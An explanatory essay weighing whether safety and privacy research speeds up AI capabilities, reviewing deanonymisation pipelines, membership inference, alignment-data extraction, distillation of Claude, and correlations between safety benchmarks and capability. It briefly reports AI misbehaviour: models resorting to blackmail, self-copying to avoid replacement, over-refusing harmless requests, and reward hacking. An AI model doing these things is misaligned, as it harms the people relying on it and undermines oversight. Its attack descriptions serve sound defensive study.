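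Hughes and colleagues strengthened this attack by using a third classifier to pick out ambiguous conversations and concentrating on those. Against a classifier that detects users who may need emotional support, they found 19% of the training conversations labelled as distress, while wrongly flagging 5% of conversations from outside the training data. That was 3.5 times as many as the standard attack, which therefore found about 5.4%, hardly better than guessing.

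The paper describes this as recovering conversations, but an attacker must already have a conversation's text to test whether it was in the training data. The 19% also refers to the ambiguous conversations selected for the paper, not the whole training set. Most of the conversations an attacker flags could still be wrong. If she tests 1,000 ambiguous conversations and 100 of them were in the training data, she correctly flags 19 and wrongly flags 45.

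A thief who already has a copy of someone's chatbot conversation would therefore learn little more from this attack, except perhaps that the company had labelled the conversation as distress. The attack is more useful to a user who suspects a company of training on her conversations without permission, but it produces so many false alarms that it would give her only weak evidence.

The study made no model more capable in general, so it didn't advance the frontier. The team published its code, which may have spread the ability to attack classifiers a little. But the attack requires the classifier's exact confidence score, and someone using a chatbot usually sees only whether the chatbot refuses to continue. Classifiers that anyone can download would be easier targets.

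The team also tested defences. Removing the ambiguous conversations from the training data looked unpromising because their content didn't distinguish them from the rest. Adding moderate random noise to the classifier's output lowered the attack's AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05 and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The most useful finding was how a company can make up for having too few examples of distress. Duplicating each example raised the attack's AUROC by 0.11 on average. Adding paraphrases instead lowered it by 0.08 to 0.10, depending on the number added, and made the classifier more accurate. Because the classifier is meant to find people who may need help, the added accuracy is also a safety gain.

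### Applying what models can already do

In the simplest experiment of their deanonymisation study, Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, gave an AI agent with web search a summary of each person's posts, and asked it to identify the person.

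The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67% (its recall), gave the wrong name for 25, and gave no name for the rest. Of the names it gave, 90% were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, recall was between 25% and 52% and precision between 72% and 90%.

The team also tried the agent on redacted interviews that Anthropic had published about how scientists used AI, some of which Tianshi Li had already attacked. From the 125 interviews, they chose 33 in which the scientists discussed their past research. The agent named 11 people, and the team judged nine of those names to be right after checking them by hand. Li had identified six people from 24 interviews, so the success rates were almost the same, at 27% and 25%. This part of the study therefore added little to what Li had already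 shown.

To attack thousands of accounts at once, Lermen and colleagues designed a procedure with four stages:

- Extract: a language model condenses each person's posts into a short profile of interests, work and other personal details.
- Search: software compares the profiles and finds the most similar candidates.
- Reason: a stronger model reads the closest candidates and chooses the likeliest match, or none.
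- Calibrate: the attacker ranks the matches by confidence and discards the doubtful ones.

They tested this by trying to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. For comparison, they adapted an older attack that had linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
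| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Extract, search and reason | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The older attack was at a disadvantage here because it was designed for structured data such as film ratings. For a fairer comparison, the team tested both attacks on 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in several communities. The new method's recall was only 8.5% at 90% precision, though still well above the older attack's. Recall depended heavily on how much people had posted, rising from 3.1% for those who mentioned only one film in both sets of posts to 48.1% for those who mentioned at least ten.

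### How far the results extend to real targets

In these tests, everyone the attacker looked for had an account in the collection. In practice, many targets won't, and the attacker may name an innocent stranger instead. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

Precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who have an account in the collection. T is the share of those targets whom the attacker matches correctly, and W is the share matched to the wrong account. F is the share of targets without an account for whom the attacker still names someone. Suppose T is 30% and both W and F are 1%. Precision is then 97% if every target has an account, but 23% if only one in 100 does, in which case most of the people the attacker names are not the target.

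An attacker can restore precision by acting only on the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that recall would still be at least 9% at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had an account. But that would require the attack to falsely match no more than about one in a million people without an account, and they tested only 5,000 such people, far too few to measure so low a rate. They call the claim that the attack works under these conditions a conjecture.

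The results for larger collections are more solid. When the number of Hacker News candidates rose from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell only from 68.3% to 55.2%. The team projects recall of about 45% for a million candidates, which extends that trend to a collection roughly 11 times larger.

### Who gains from cheap deanonymisation

The study doesn't advance frontier capabilities. According to Lermen and colleagues, the models didn't necessarily do better than a skilled investigator, but they did the work much more cheaply. This makes the ability available to people who couldn't have afforded an investigator. In CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*, Daniel Paleka, one of the researchers, said that a model can search someone's posts for signs of nationality, location or employer in five seconds and for pennies.

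A stalker with one target gains little from the four-stage design, since an agent with web search can try to identify the target from a summary of their posts. The design is more useful to people who want to identify thousands of accounts, such as data brokers, governments and scammers. One of the team's ranking methods works only with many targets. But an intelligence agency or a large data broker probably employs people who could have designed something similar, so the paper may help smaller organisations most.

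Paleka expected insurers and background-check companies to be interested in deanonymisation. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, thought AI companies might sell it as a product. CyberScoop reports that Grok, xAI's chatbot, revealed the legal name and address of an adult film actress who had used a stage name since 2012. That suggests ordinary chatbots already put people at risk, whatever researchers publish.

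Lermen and colleagues published to give people time to prepare, but they withheld their code, their processed data, and the agent with its exact prompts and settings. They thought releasing the code would make it trivial to attack people who really were anonymous, and that nobody should distribute real users' profiles as research material.

One defence suggested in the study is for researchers to run the attack on a dataset before an organisation publishes it, to check whether an AI agent can identify the people in it. At $4 each, testing all 125 interviews would have cost Anthropic about $500. The company could then have removed more details or kept the riskiest interviews private. This is probably the most practical use of the study, because it can protect people before anyone has copied their words.

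### Recovering the data that makes a model good

Some attacks let one developer acquire abilities that another has paid for. After training a model on general text, developers fine-tune it on carefully chosen questions and answers. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this alignment data, using the term broadly to cover examples of good mathematics as well as safe behaviour. Many companies keep this data secret because it helps make their models competitive.

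Developers usually introduce the markers that separate a user's words from the model's only at this later stage. Barbero and colleagues gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model wrote a question and answer of its own. They repeated this a million times with OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is also public, and compared the results with the real training examples.

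Many generated questions differed only slightly from real ones. In one, the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with different wrong answers. The two versions scored 0.70 for similarity of characters, below the usual threshold for memorisation, but 0.99 for similarity of meaning. The researchers estimate that comparing characters would miss at least nine-tenths of what an attacker can extract.

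They then trained a smaller version of OLMo 2 on about 930,000 extracted examples and another copy on the original data. These are some of the scores:

| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 61.23% | 60.52% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.77% | 78.47% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 20.77% | 17.05% |
| IFE (following instructions) | 66.17% | 50.28% |

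The model trained on extracted data did about as well overall but was clearly worse at following instructions. Some of its success may be due to Gemini 2.5, a much stronger model that the researchers used to filter and process the examples. The reported tests don't check whether the model refuses dangerous requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether safe behaviour transfers along with mathematical ability.

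This attack doesn't advance the frontier, because the new model only approaches what an existing one can do. It could spread capabilities to developers who can't afford to collect good examples. Developers who release a model but keep its data secret lose the most. Barbero and colleagues tested only open models and say the attack doesn't immediately work on closed ones, where the company controls the markers. They don't propose a defence for open models, and protecting one would be difficult after thousands of people have downloaded it.

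Barbero and colleagues' work probably helped people who want to copy models less than it might seem, because other researchers had already used the same kind of prompt to generate training data. Those researchers had suspected that some of the output came from the model's own training data. Barbero and colleagues confirmed this, which gives developers a reason to keep confidential material out of any model they plan to release.

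### Copying through a chatbot's answers

Companies don't need to extract the original examples if they can buy good answers. Distillation means training one model on another's output, and companies often use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using distillation to copy Claude. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all.

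That is only about 670 exchanges per account, so a single account needn't look unusual. Anthropic says it recognised the copying from patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar requests about the same narrow skill. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Some of DeepSeek's requests asked for acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these answers to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

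The volume is large enough to matter, since Barbero and colleagues changed a small model's performance with fewer than a million examples. But nobody outside these companies can tell how much of their progress came from Claude, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic also supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, and argues that copying makes those limits look less effective than they are. China has rejected such accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people accuse the American companies of training on other people's work without permission.

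If the accusations are right, copying spreads frontier abilities without advancing them. Anthropic's main safety concern is that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) used American models' hacking skills to develop GLM-5.3. Anyone can download that model, and a US assessment found it better at cyberattacks than any earlier model of its kind. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

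Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gave early evidence that new defences had left copiers with around 90 to 99% less data. Anthropic can count only the copying it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. The defences mainly protect the reasoning Claude writes out before answering, which copiers value more than the answers. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, but Tom's Hardware reports that copiers can buy records of other people's legitimate conversations, which bans don't prevent.

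These defences have drawbacks. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue, and that its filter wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use. A service that handles a billion legitimate requests could still wrongly flag nearly a million of them. Hiding a model's reasoning may also make it harder for outside researchers to check how the model reached a dangerous answer.

A defence against copying a model can slow the spread of dangerous abilities and still help advance frontier capabilities. If rivals can't cheaply reproduce a model, its developer can charge more for it and spend the money on a better one. People therefore have more reason to welcome this defence if they worry mostly about hackers with unrestricted models than if they worry mostly about the pace of frontier research.

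### Methods that developers reuse

Attack research can also produce techniques that improve ordinary models. The clearest historical example comes from research on attacks that fool a model, rather than on privacy attacks. Training models on images altered to fool them usually made them less accurate on normal images, but in 2019 a team from Google and Johns Hopkins University developed a method called AdvProp that avoided this loss.

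Altered images have different statistical properties from normal ones, and a network that processes both together adjusts poorly to either. AdvProp kept separate statistics for each during training and used only those for normal images afterwards. This raised a large model's accuracy on ImageNet by about 0.7 percentage points. Another method, FreeLB, made small changes to the numbers that represent words, which raised the score of BERT, then a widely used language model, from 78.3 to 79.4 on a set of language tests.

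These methods improved general capabilities a little, and AdvProp slightly advanced the state of the art in image recognition. But the researchers behind these gains were deliberately looking for better accuracy, so it would be unfair to blame everyone who had studied attacks before them. The critics' point is stronger for the field as a whole, because AdvProp's designers could hardly have reused altered images if nobody had studied them.

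Privacy attacks have added less to capabilities so far. Barbero and colleagues' method of comparing meanings could help developers find near-duplicates in their own training data, and paraphrasing might help classifiers unrelated to safety. Neither seems likely to change what frontier models can do.

### Doubts about how serious the attacks are

Domingo-Ferrer thinks attacks on training data are much less effective in practice than the research suggests. One reason he gives is that a record may belong to someone similar. He also cites a review he wrote with two colleagues, which found that none of the membership inference attacks they examined worked reliably, and with a reasonable amount of computation, against an accurate model that hadn't overfitted.

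He also argues that reconstructing a whole table of training records would take an enormous amount of computation. With 100 ages, 500 jobs, 10,000 postcodes and 1,000 levels of income, an attacker would need 500 billion tests to try every possible record. But a neighbour who already knows a man's age, job and postcode needs only 1,000 tests to try every income, although she may still confuse him with somebody else.

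Some attacks worry him even less because they reveal only a general fact about the training data, such as whether an image generator was trained mostly on pictures of white men. He thinks these attacks are more useful for checking a model for bias than for spying on anyone.

Domingo-Ferrer's doubts apply only partly to the study of safety classifiers. A long conversation is unlikely to match someone else's word for word, so its author can't easily claim that it belongs to a stranger. He also accepts that membership can reveal a sensitive fact if everyone in the training data shares it, and that models are far more vulnerable to attacks on their fine-tuning data. Both exceptions are relevant to a classifier fine-tuned on conversations with people in distress. But he is right that an attacker often learns little from membership inference, especially when she already has the conversation.

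He points out that someone who extracts text from a model usually can't confirm that it came from the training data. This uncertainty protects patients much more than it hinders a company that wants to copy the model's abilities, because an invented medical note exposes nobody, whereas a good mathematics problem is just as useful if the model made it up. His argument doesn't apply to deanonymisation from public posts, which requires no training data.

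If membership inference rarely works in practice, papers about it neither endanger nor protect many people. Domingo-Ferrer concludes that defences which greatly reduce a model's usefulness, such as differential privacy, may often be unnecessary. A hospital that went without them would probably get a more accurate model. A paper that casts doubt on privacy attacks could therefore raise capabilities more than one that demonstrates an attack, and patients would be little worse off if he is right.

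## Whether safety gains can be measured apart from capability gains

If a funder wants safety research to achieve more than ordinary progress, they have to know how much safety ordinary progress brings. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) estimated this for anomaly detection in image models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to do the same for many kinds of safety test in language models. Hendrycks contributed the idea, so the study partly tests his own view.

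### From many scores to one correlation

The method starts with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model that does well on one capability benchmark usually does well on others, so principal component analysis can reduce its many scores to one. The analysis finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most across models, and each model's result on that combination is its capabilities score.

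The next step is to compare the capabilities score with a safety benchmark by Spearman correlation, which measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if both put the models in the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For n models without ties:

Correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here are five invented models with two capability tests and three safety tests. A higher safety score is always safer.

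| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capabilities score | Avoiding misconceptions | Fair decisions | Lacking weapons knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 10 | −2.0 | 30 | 62 | 80 |
| Q | 60 | 20 | −0.5 | 50 | 54 | 70 |
| R | 50 | 40 | 0.0 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| S | 70 | 30 | 0.5 | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| T | 80 | 50 | 2.0 | 75 | 58 | 40 |
| Correlation with capabilities score | | | | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

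The average is 60 for knowledge and 30 for maths, and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is about 14 for both. Model S is 10 points above average in knowledge, or 0.71 standard deviations, and exactly average in maths. With only two tests that rise together, each gets a weight of about 0.71, so S scores 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0, or 0.5. This score captures 85% of the variation in the two tests.

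On the misconceptions test, Q and R swap places and the other models keep their rank. The squared rank differences add up to 2, which gives a correlation of 0.9. A developer who builds a more capable model could expect a better result on this test but a worse one on the weapons test.

### What the models of 2024 showed

Ren and colleagues used 12 capability benchmarks and 26 chat models. One capabilities score captured about 71% of the variation. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, with Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B at the top, so the results are a record of that period. These are some of the correlations:

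| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
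| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench, with human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get around its refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for making weapons | −0.89 |

For comparison, the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of about 0.82. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low. They conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to general capabilities and the computing power used in training. One of these is ETHICS, which their co-author Hendrycks helped to create.

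A benchmark's name is a poor guide to whether its scores track general capabilities. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions where the passage doesn't contain the answer and another where it does. Scores on the first set had a correlation of −0.37 with general capabilities. Scores on the second set, which is mostly a reading test, had a correlation of 0.77.

The scoring formula can matter as much as the questions. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, combines two things:

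Brier score = squared calibration error + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

This simplified version applies to a model that is equally confident in all its answers, and a lower score is better. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. The first scores 0.24 and the second 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the second model's better score comes entirely from accuracy. Among the real chat models, Brier score performance had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, but when Ren and colleagues measured calibration error alone, the correlation was only 0.20.

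### Safetywashing as an accusation

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting work as safety research when it doesn't improve safety more than it improves other things. They think this can happen without intent to deceive. People may assume that whatever a company's safety team publishes is about safety. Companies also want to look responsible, and researchers applying for safety grants have a reason to describe their work as safety research.

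A high correlation shows that a benchmark could be used in this way, but not that any particular company has done so. To show that, a critic needs an example of a company presenting the effect of a more capable model as an advance in safety. Ren and colleagues offer one when they criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on the easier BBQ questions as a safety measure. But a company that says only that its new model makes fewer factual errors hasn't misled anyone.

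*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) repeats the accusation that ordinary scaling can be presented as safety progress, but it relies on earlier analyses for this claim, so it adds little new evidence.

### Tests on newer models

The closest thing to a repeat is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), in which Desai, Truong and colleagues studied 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They left out eight benchmarks that didn't rank models reliably, then compared the rankings on the rest. Their models include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash, but not the strongest models of 2026.

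Desai and colleagues found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. This broadly supports the 2024 result, and the findings held when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately. They also found that tests scored by another language model tended to correlate with each other, whatever they were meant to measure. Some of the correlation between benchmarks may therefore come from how researchers score the answers.

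*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for caution. It tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Models' official R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the correlation was only 0.16 when models were scored just on how often they recognised harmless records. A program that always answered "unsafe" would also get a higher official score than five of the 21 models with valid results.

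The results also depended on the choice of models. The figure of 0.16 comes from 20 models, but it was 0.85 for the first nine. Two of the safety benchmarks seemed to conflict when Wang and colleagues had tested seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but were almost uncorrelated (0.02) once they had tested 18.

The correlations in the 2024 table come from 26 models. If the models were independent and there were no real relationship, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than 0.39, positive or negative, about one time in 20. But eight of the models belonged to a single family, Qwen 1.5, so they were hardly independent. The correlations around 0.8 are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the −0.31 for jailbreaks might be.

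Wang and colleagues also found evidence that some safety differences are separate from capability. They compared how well 19 models avoided harmful tasks as agents with how well the models resisted jailbreaks. After adjusting for scores on two knowledge tests, the correlation was 0.72, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 0.97. Both safety tests measure whether models go along with harmful requests, so this is evidence for only one kind of safety. Models from different developers also differed in safety when their knowledge scores were similar, which suggests that what a developer does affects safety.

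### Where privacy falls

Ren and colleagues included no privacy benchmark, while Desai and colleagues included two that measure very different things. ConfAIde compares a model's judgement of how sensitive some information is with people's judgements. PersonalInfoLeak counts how often a model gives away personal information. A more capable model might well do better on the first because it understands people better and worse on the second because it remembers more, a difference that a single correlation for "privacy" would hide.

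Ordinary progress in capabilities doesn't seem to help prevent leaks of training data. Smith and colleagues reported that memorisation grows with model size, and developers have often made models more capable by making them larger. If nothing else changes, the next model will leak more than the last. A defence against such leaks is a good candidate for safety research by the standard Ren and colleagues propose, because waiting for better models won't prevent the leaks.

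But size isn't the same as capability, and developers rarely change only one thing at a time. In the tests of Google's Gemma models reported with VaultGemma, newer models had memorised less than older ones, even without differential privacy, so leakage needn't rise with every generation. The improvement may have come from work to reduce memorisation, so it doesn't show that progress alone solved the problem.

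General capability gains don't help against deanonymisation, because they improve the skills the attack relies on. A company can train a model to refuse these requests, but the model won't start refusing just because it gets better at reading.

### What correlations across models leave out

Suppose a developer trains three models on the same data, which contains 1,000 sensitive records, and then trains them again after removing duplicates. These invented figures show how many records each model leaks:

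| Model size (parameters) | Original data | Duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 | 5 |
| 10 billion | 20 | 10 |
| 100 billion | 40 | 20 |

If the larger models are more capable, the correlation between capability and privacy is −1 in both columns. Yet removing duplicates halves the leaks at every size. A developer who replaced the smallest undefended model with the middle defended one would see 10 leaks both before and after, and might conclude that removing duplicates had no effect.

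Spearman correlation also ignores the size of differences. If five models scored 50.1, 50.2, 50.3, 50.4 and 50.5 on a safety test, their scores could correlate perfectly with capability even though the models were almost equally safe. Ren and colleagues therefore also looked at how steeply scores rose with capability. MACHIAVELLI scores changed little between models, so its correlation of −0.50 is less alarming than it sounds.

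Safety scores could also rise with capability because of safety research, if the companies with the most capable models also do the most safety training. Ren and colleagues partly checked this by analysing 27 base models, which haven't had the training that turns a model into a chatbot. TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 0.70 with capability, so that training can't be the main explanation there. For jailbreaks, the correlation was −0.79 for base models and −0.31 for chat models, as one would expect if training had offset some of the danger that comes with capability.

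A safety property can be important even if it correlates highly with capabilities. Ren and colleagues suggest that safety researchers leave such properties alone, because more capable models will probably improve on them anyway. That is reasonable advice for choosing a long-term research topic, but it is less help to a patient whose chatbot gives her false information about a drug this year. A score can also rise without reaching an acceptable level. The anomaly detectors, for example, would still make errors after image models became perfectly accurate.

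A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues say themselves. A test scored by coin tosses, for example, would have a correlation near zero.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give a more realistic reason for doubt. Many benchmarks, including ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI, describe a short hypothetical situation and have the model choose or judge an action. An agent may have to pick out the important fact from emails, files and chat messages, and it can do much more than select an option. A model that says it wouldn't copy itself to avoid being replaced might behave differently when it finds an email saying it will be replaced. They accept that how far the answers predict behaviour is still an open question, so their argument supports testing agents directly but doesn't prove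 that the questionnaires are worthless.

The direction of a correlation between capability and safety scores can also mislead. WMDP scores worsen as capability increases because the benchmark measures what a model knows, whether or not the model would share it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people may judge GPT-5 worse than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can produce harmful output, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't. GPT-2 is safe in this respect only because it is incompetent, so its safety can't be credited to safety research.

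### Comparing the same model with and without a method

A more direct way to judge a safety method is to apply it to one copy of a model but not another, then give both the same safety and capability tests. If the training data, computing power and instructions are otherwise the same, researchers can attribute differences in the results to the method. Mazeika and colleagues did a simple version of this when they checked that their defence against harmful requests hadn't significantly lowered a model's MT-Bench score.

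Even the Brier score is more useful for comparing two copies of a model, because they will often have similar accuracy and a better score is then more likely to reflect better calibration. Researchers should still report accuracy separately in case the method changed it.

A method that raises capability needs another comparison, with a copy that reaches the same capability through ordinary training. These figures are invented:

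| | Starting model | With the method | Ordinary training to the same capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 60 | 64 | 64 |
| Truthful answers | 50% | 60% | 57% |
| Sensitive records leaked | 20 | 10 | 22 |

Between the first two versions, the method's gain in truthfulness is ten percentage points, but ordinary training would have produced seven of those. The same comparison understates the privacy benefit, because the method prevents 10 leaks relative to the starting model but 12 relative to an equally capable model.

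It is tempting to combine the two axes into one number. *Libra-Leaderboard*, a ranking of 26 models by Li, Han and colleagues (2024), uses a formula that rewards balance, with both scores between 0 and 1:

Overall score = 1 − √(((1 − safety)² + (1 − capability)²) / 2)

A model that scores 0.7 on both safety and capability gets 0.70 overall, while one that scores 0.5 on safety and 0.9 on capability gets 0.64, although both average 0.7. This scoring makes sense for someone choosing a chatbot, but it would be a mistake to judge a safety method by it, because a model stuck at 0.5 for safety can raise its overall score to 0.64 just by improving its capability from 0.7 to 0.9.

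The result also depends on which safety tests researchers choose. The tests should include attacks designed for the particular defence, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Desai and colleagues found that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A chatbot that won't help a stalker compare two writing samples may also refuse to help a biographer, and a test with only harmful requests would miss this. Repeating the comparison on models of several sizes would show whether the method is likely to keep working as models grow.

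Some evidence suggests that targeted methods can pass such a test. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that fine-tuning for safety reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than greater capability alone would predict. The review presents this as grounds for cautious optimism.

Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons. They note that early work on image models' robustness used measures that controlled for capability, but later work drifted away from them. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers will want to raise their scores in the easiest way. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer benchmarks whose scores don't rise with capability. Such benchmarks would help, but they can't show how a method affects a model's capabilities. A conference or funder could require researchers to report both safety and capability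 scores, much as some already require an ethics statement.

Measuring a method's effect is expensive when the method has to be part of training from the beginning, because someone has to train a large model twice, once with the method and once without it. Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3, but the two models also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Researchers can use smaller models, but then they have to assume that the results hold for larger ones.

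Attack research needs a different experiment because it may change what its readers can do without changing the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, and researchers could adapt this method to measure the effect of a publication. For deanonymisation, they could recruit volunteers who agree to be identified and give two groups of investigators the same chatbot and amount of time. Only one group would read the paper by Lermen and colleagues. If that group identified 30 of 100 volunteers and the other identified 28, the paper would have added little to what investigators could already do with the chatbot. A third group could use the paper's advice to defend volunteers' accounts, so that the experiment measured protection as well as harm.

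## What safety research gains from stronger models and what faster progress costs

Experiments like these can measure the effect of one method or paper, but not whether safety research as a whole benefits when AI improves faster. Anthropic and OpenAI have said that safety research needs the most capable models, or at least does best with them. If they are right, a safety project that speeds up AI a little may offset some of the harm by giving other safety researchers better models.

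### How often safety research needed a frontier model

In 2026 a contributor to the forum LessWrong tried to check the companies' claim by collecting 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, drawing on three annual reviews of technical safety research. The contributor then used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to score how far each one's main result depended on frontier models. The model had enough information to score 477 of them.

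| Score | Meaning | Example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result needs no AI model | Definitions and proofs about reward hacking, where an AI earns reward without doing what its designers wanted | 59 | 12.4% |
| 2 | Weaker models are enough | A robustness method tested on small models such as Llama-2-7B | 248 | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models help, but weaker ones also show the main result | A test of whether AI agents resort to blackmail | 157 | 32.9% |
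| 4 | The result needs a frontier model | Training OpenAI's o1 to reason about written safety rules | 13 | 2.7% |

Theory or weaker models were therefore enough for 64.4% of the contributions. The privacy studies would probably range from 1 to 3. Feldman's mathematical work on memorisation would get a 1. Kandpal and colleagues' study of duplicates would get a 2 because it used models far smaller than the largest of its time. The deanonymisation study by Lermen and colleagues looks like a 3, since its first two stages already identified many people and a stronger model's reasoning roughly doubled the number.

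Influential work depended more on strong models. Among the quarter of papers with the most citations per year, 7.3% needed a frontier model and another 47.9% benefited from stronger models. Frontier companies took part in 36.3% of all contributions with known affiliations, but in 52.0% of the highly cited ones. This is the best evidence in the data for the companies' view, but it is weak evidence that frontier access produces better safety research, because people also cite a paper more when it comes from a famous company or concerns a chatbot that millions use.

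The differences between subfields are larger. All 43 papers on theory and agent foundations scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 papers on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model. Among papers on evaluations and benchmarks, 62.5% scored 3. Research on controlling and monitoring AI had the largest share of papers that needed a frontier model, at 8.9%. A pause in frontier development would therefore slow work on catching sabotage much more than work on mathematical theory.

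### Behind the frontier, but not far behind

The low figure of 2.7% doesn't mean that safety research would have gone equally well without progress in capabilities. In the blackmail study, DeepSeek-R1 resorted to blackmail in 79% of trials of the main scenario. The analysis counts that as a result from below the frontier, but DeepSeek-R1 came out the same year as the study, so nobody could have run the experiment if AI progress had stopped in 2022.

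The share of contributions that scored 1 or 2 fell from 88.0% in 2019–2022 to 61.3% in 2023, soon after capable chatbots became widely available. It then stayed nearly the same through 2025, while the share that needed a frontier model fell from 6.5% to 1.9%. Safety researchers evidently gained a lot from one large advance, but their gains from later advances are less obvious. They could also usually work somewhat behind the frontier, as Hendrycks and Mazeika advised in 2022, although someone had to build the models they used first.

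The scores are rough. The LessWrong contributor scored ten papers by hand and agreed with the language model on only five. Each disagreement was by one point and none involved a 4, but the language model gave the higher score in four of the five, so the estimated share of papers that stronger models helped may be too high. The contributor also had the language model score the same 100 papers under three sets of instructions, two of which deliberately favoured one side. The share that scored 4 was never above 5%.

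Two other problems affect that category in opposite directions. The paper on o1 scored 4 partly because it reported no weaker model that achieved the same result, but OpenAI's choice of model doesn't show that a weaker one would have failed. The data also exclude unpublished work inside AI companies, where researchers are most likely to depend on frontier models. The contributor acknowledges that gap and that the analysis can't show causation.

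### AI systems that do safety research

Stronger models can also do some of the safety research themselves. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, about 100 people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and about six times as many did by 2025. Thousands of copies of even a modestly capable AI researcher would add more labour than years of hiring. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, doesn't think people are ready to align systems smarter than themselves. He hopes instead for a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, which he considers a much easier goal.

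Some of this work is already suitable for AI. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) recommends giving AI tasks that produce a number anyone can check, such as how often a model resists jailbreaks. Even an AI that nobody fully trusts can do these, because a false claim of success is easy to detect. In privacy research, for example, an AI could try thousands of ways to extract planted records from a model and count how many it recovered. People would still have to decide whether the planted records resembled real patients' notes, and whether a defence that stopped the extraction would keep working on a more capable model.

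Cirstea argues in a forum comment that automated safety research already has stronger published results than automated capabilities research. His examples include a project in which AI discovered better algorithms for attacking language models and another on weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. He thinks safety research has an advantage because many of its experiments need little computing power, so an AI can make many more attempts for the same money. But companies have commercial reasons to keep their best capabilities results secret, so the published record probably overstates how well automated safety research compares.

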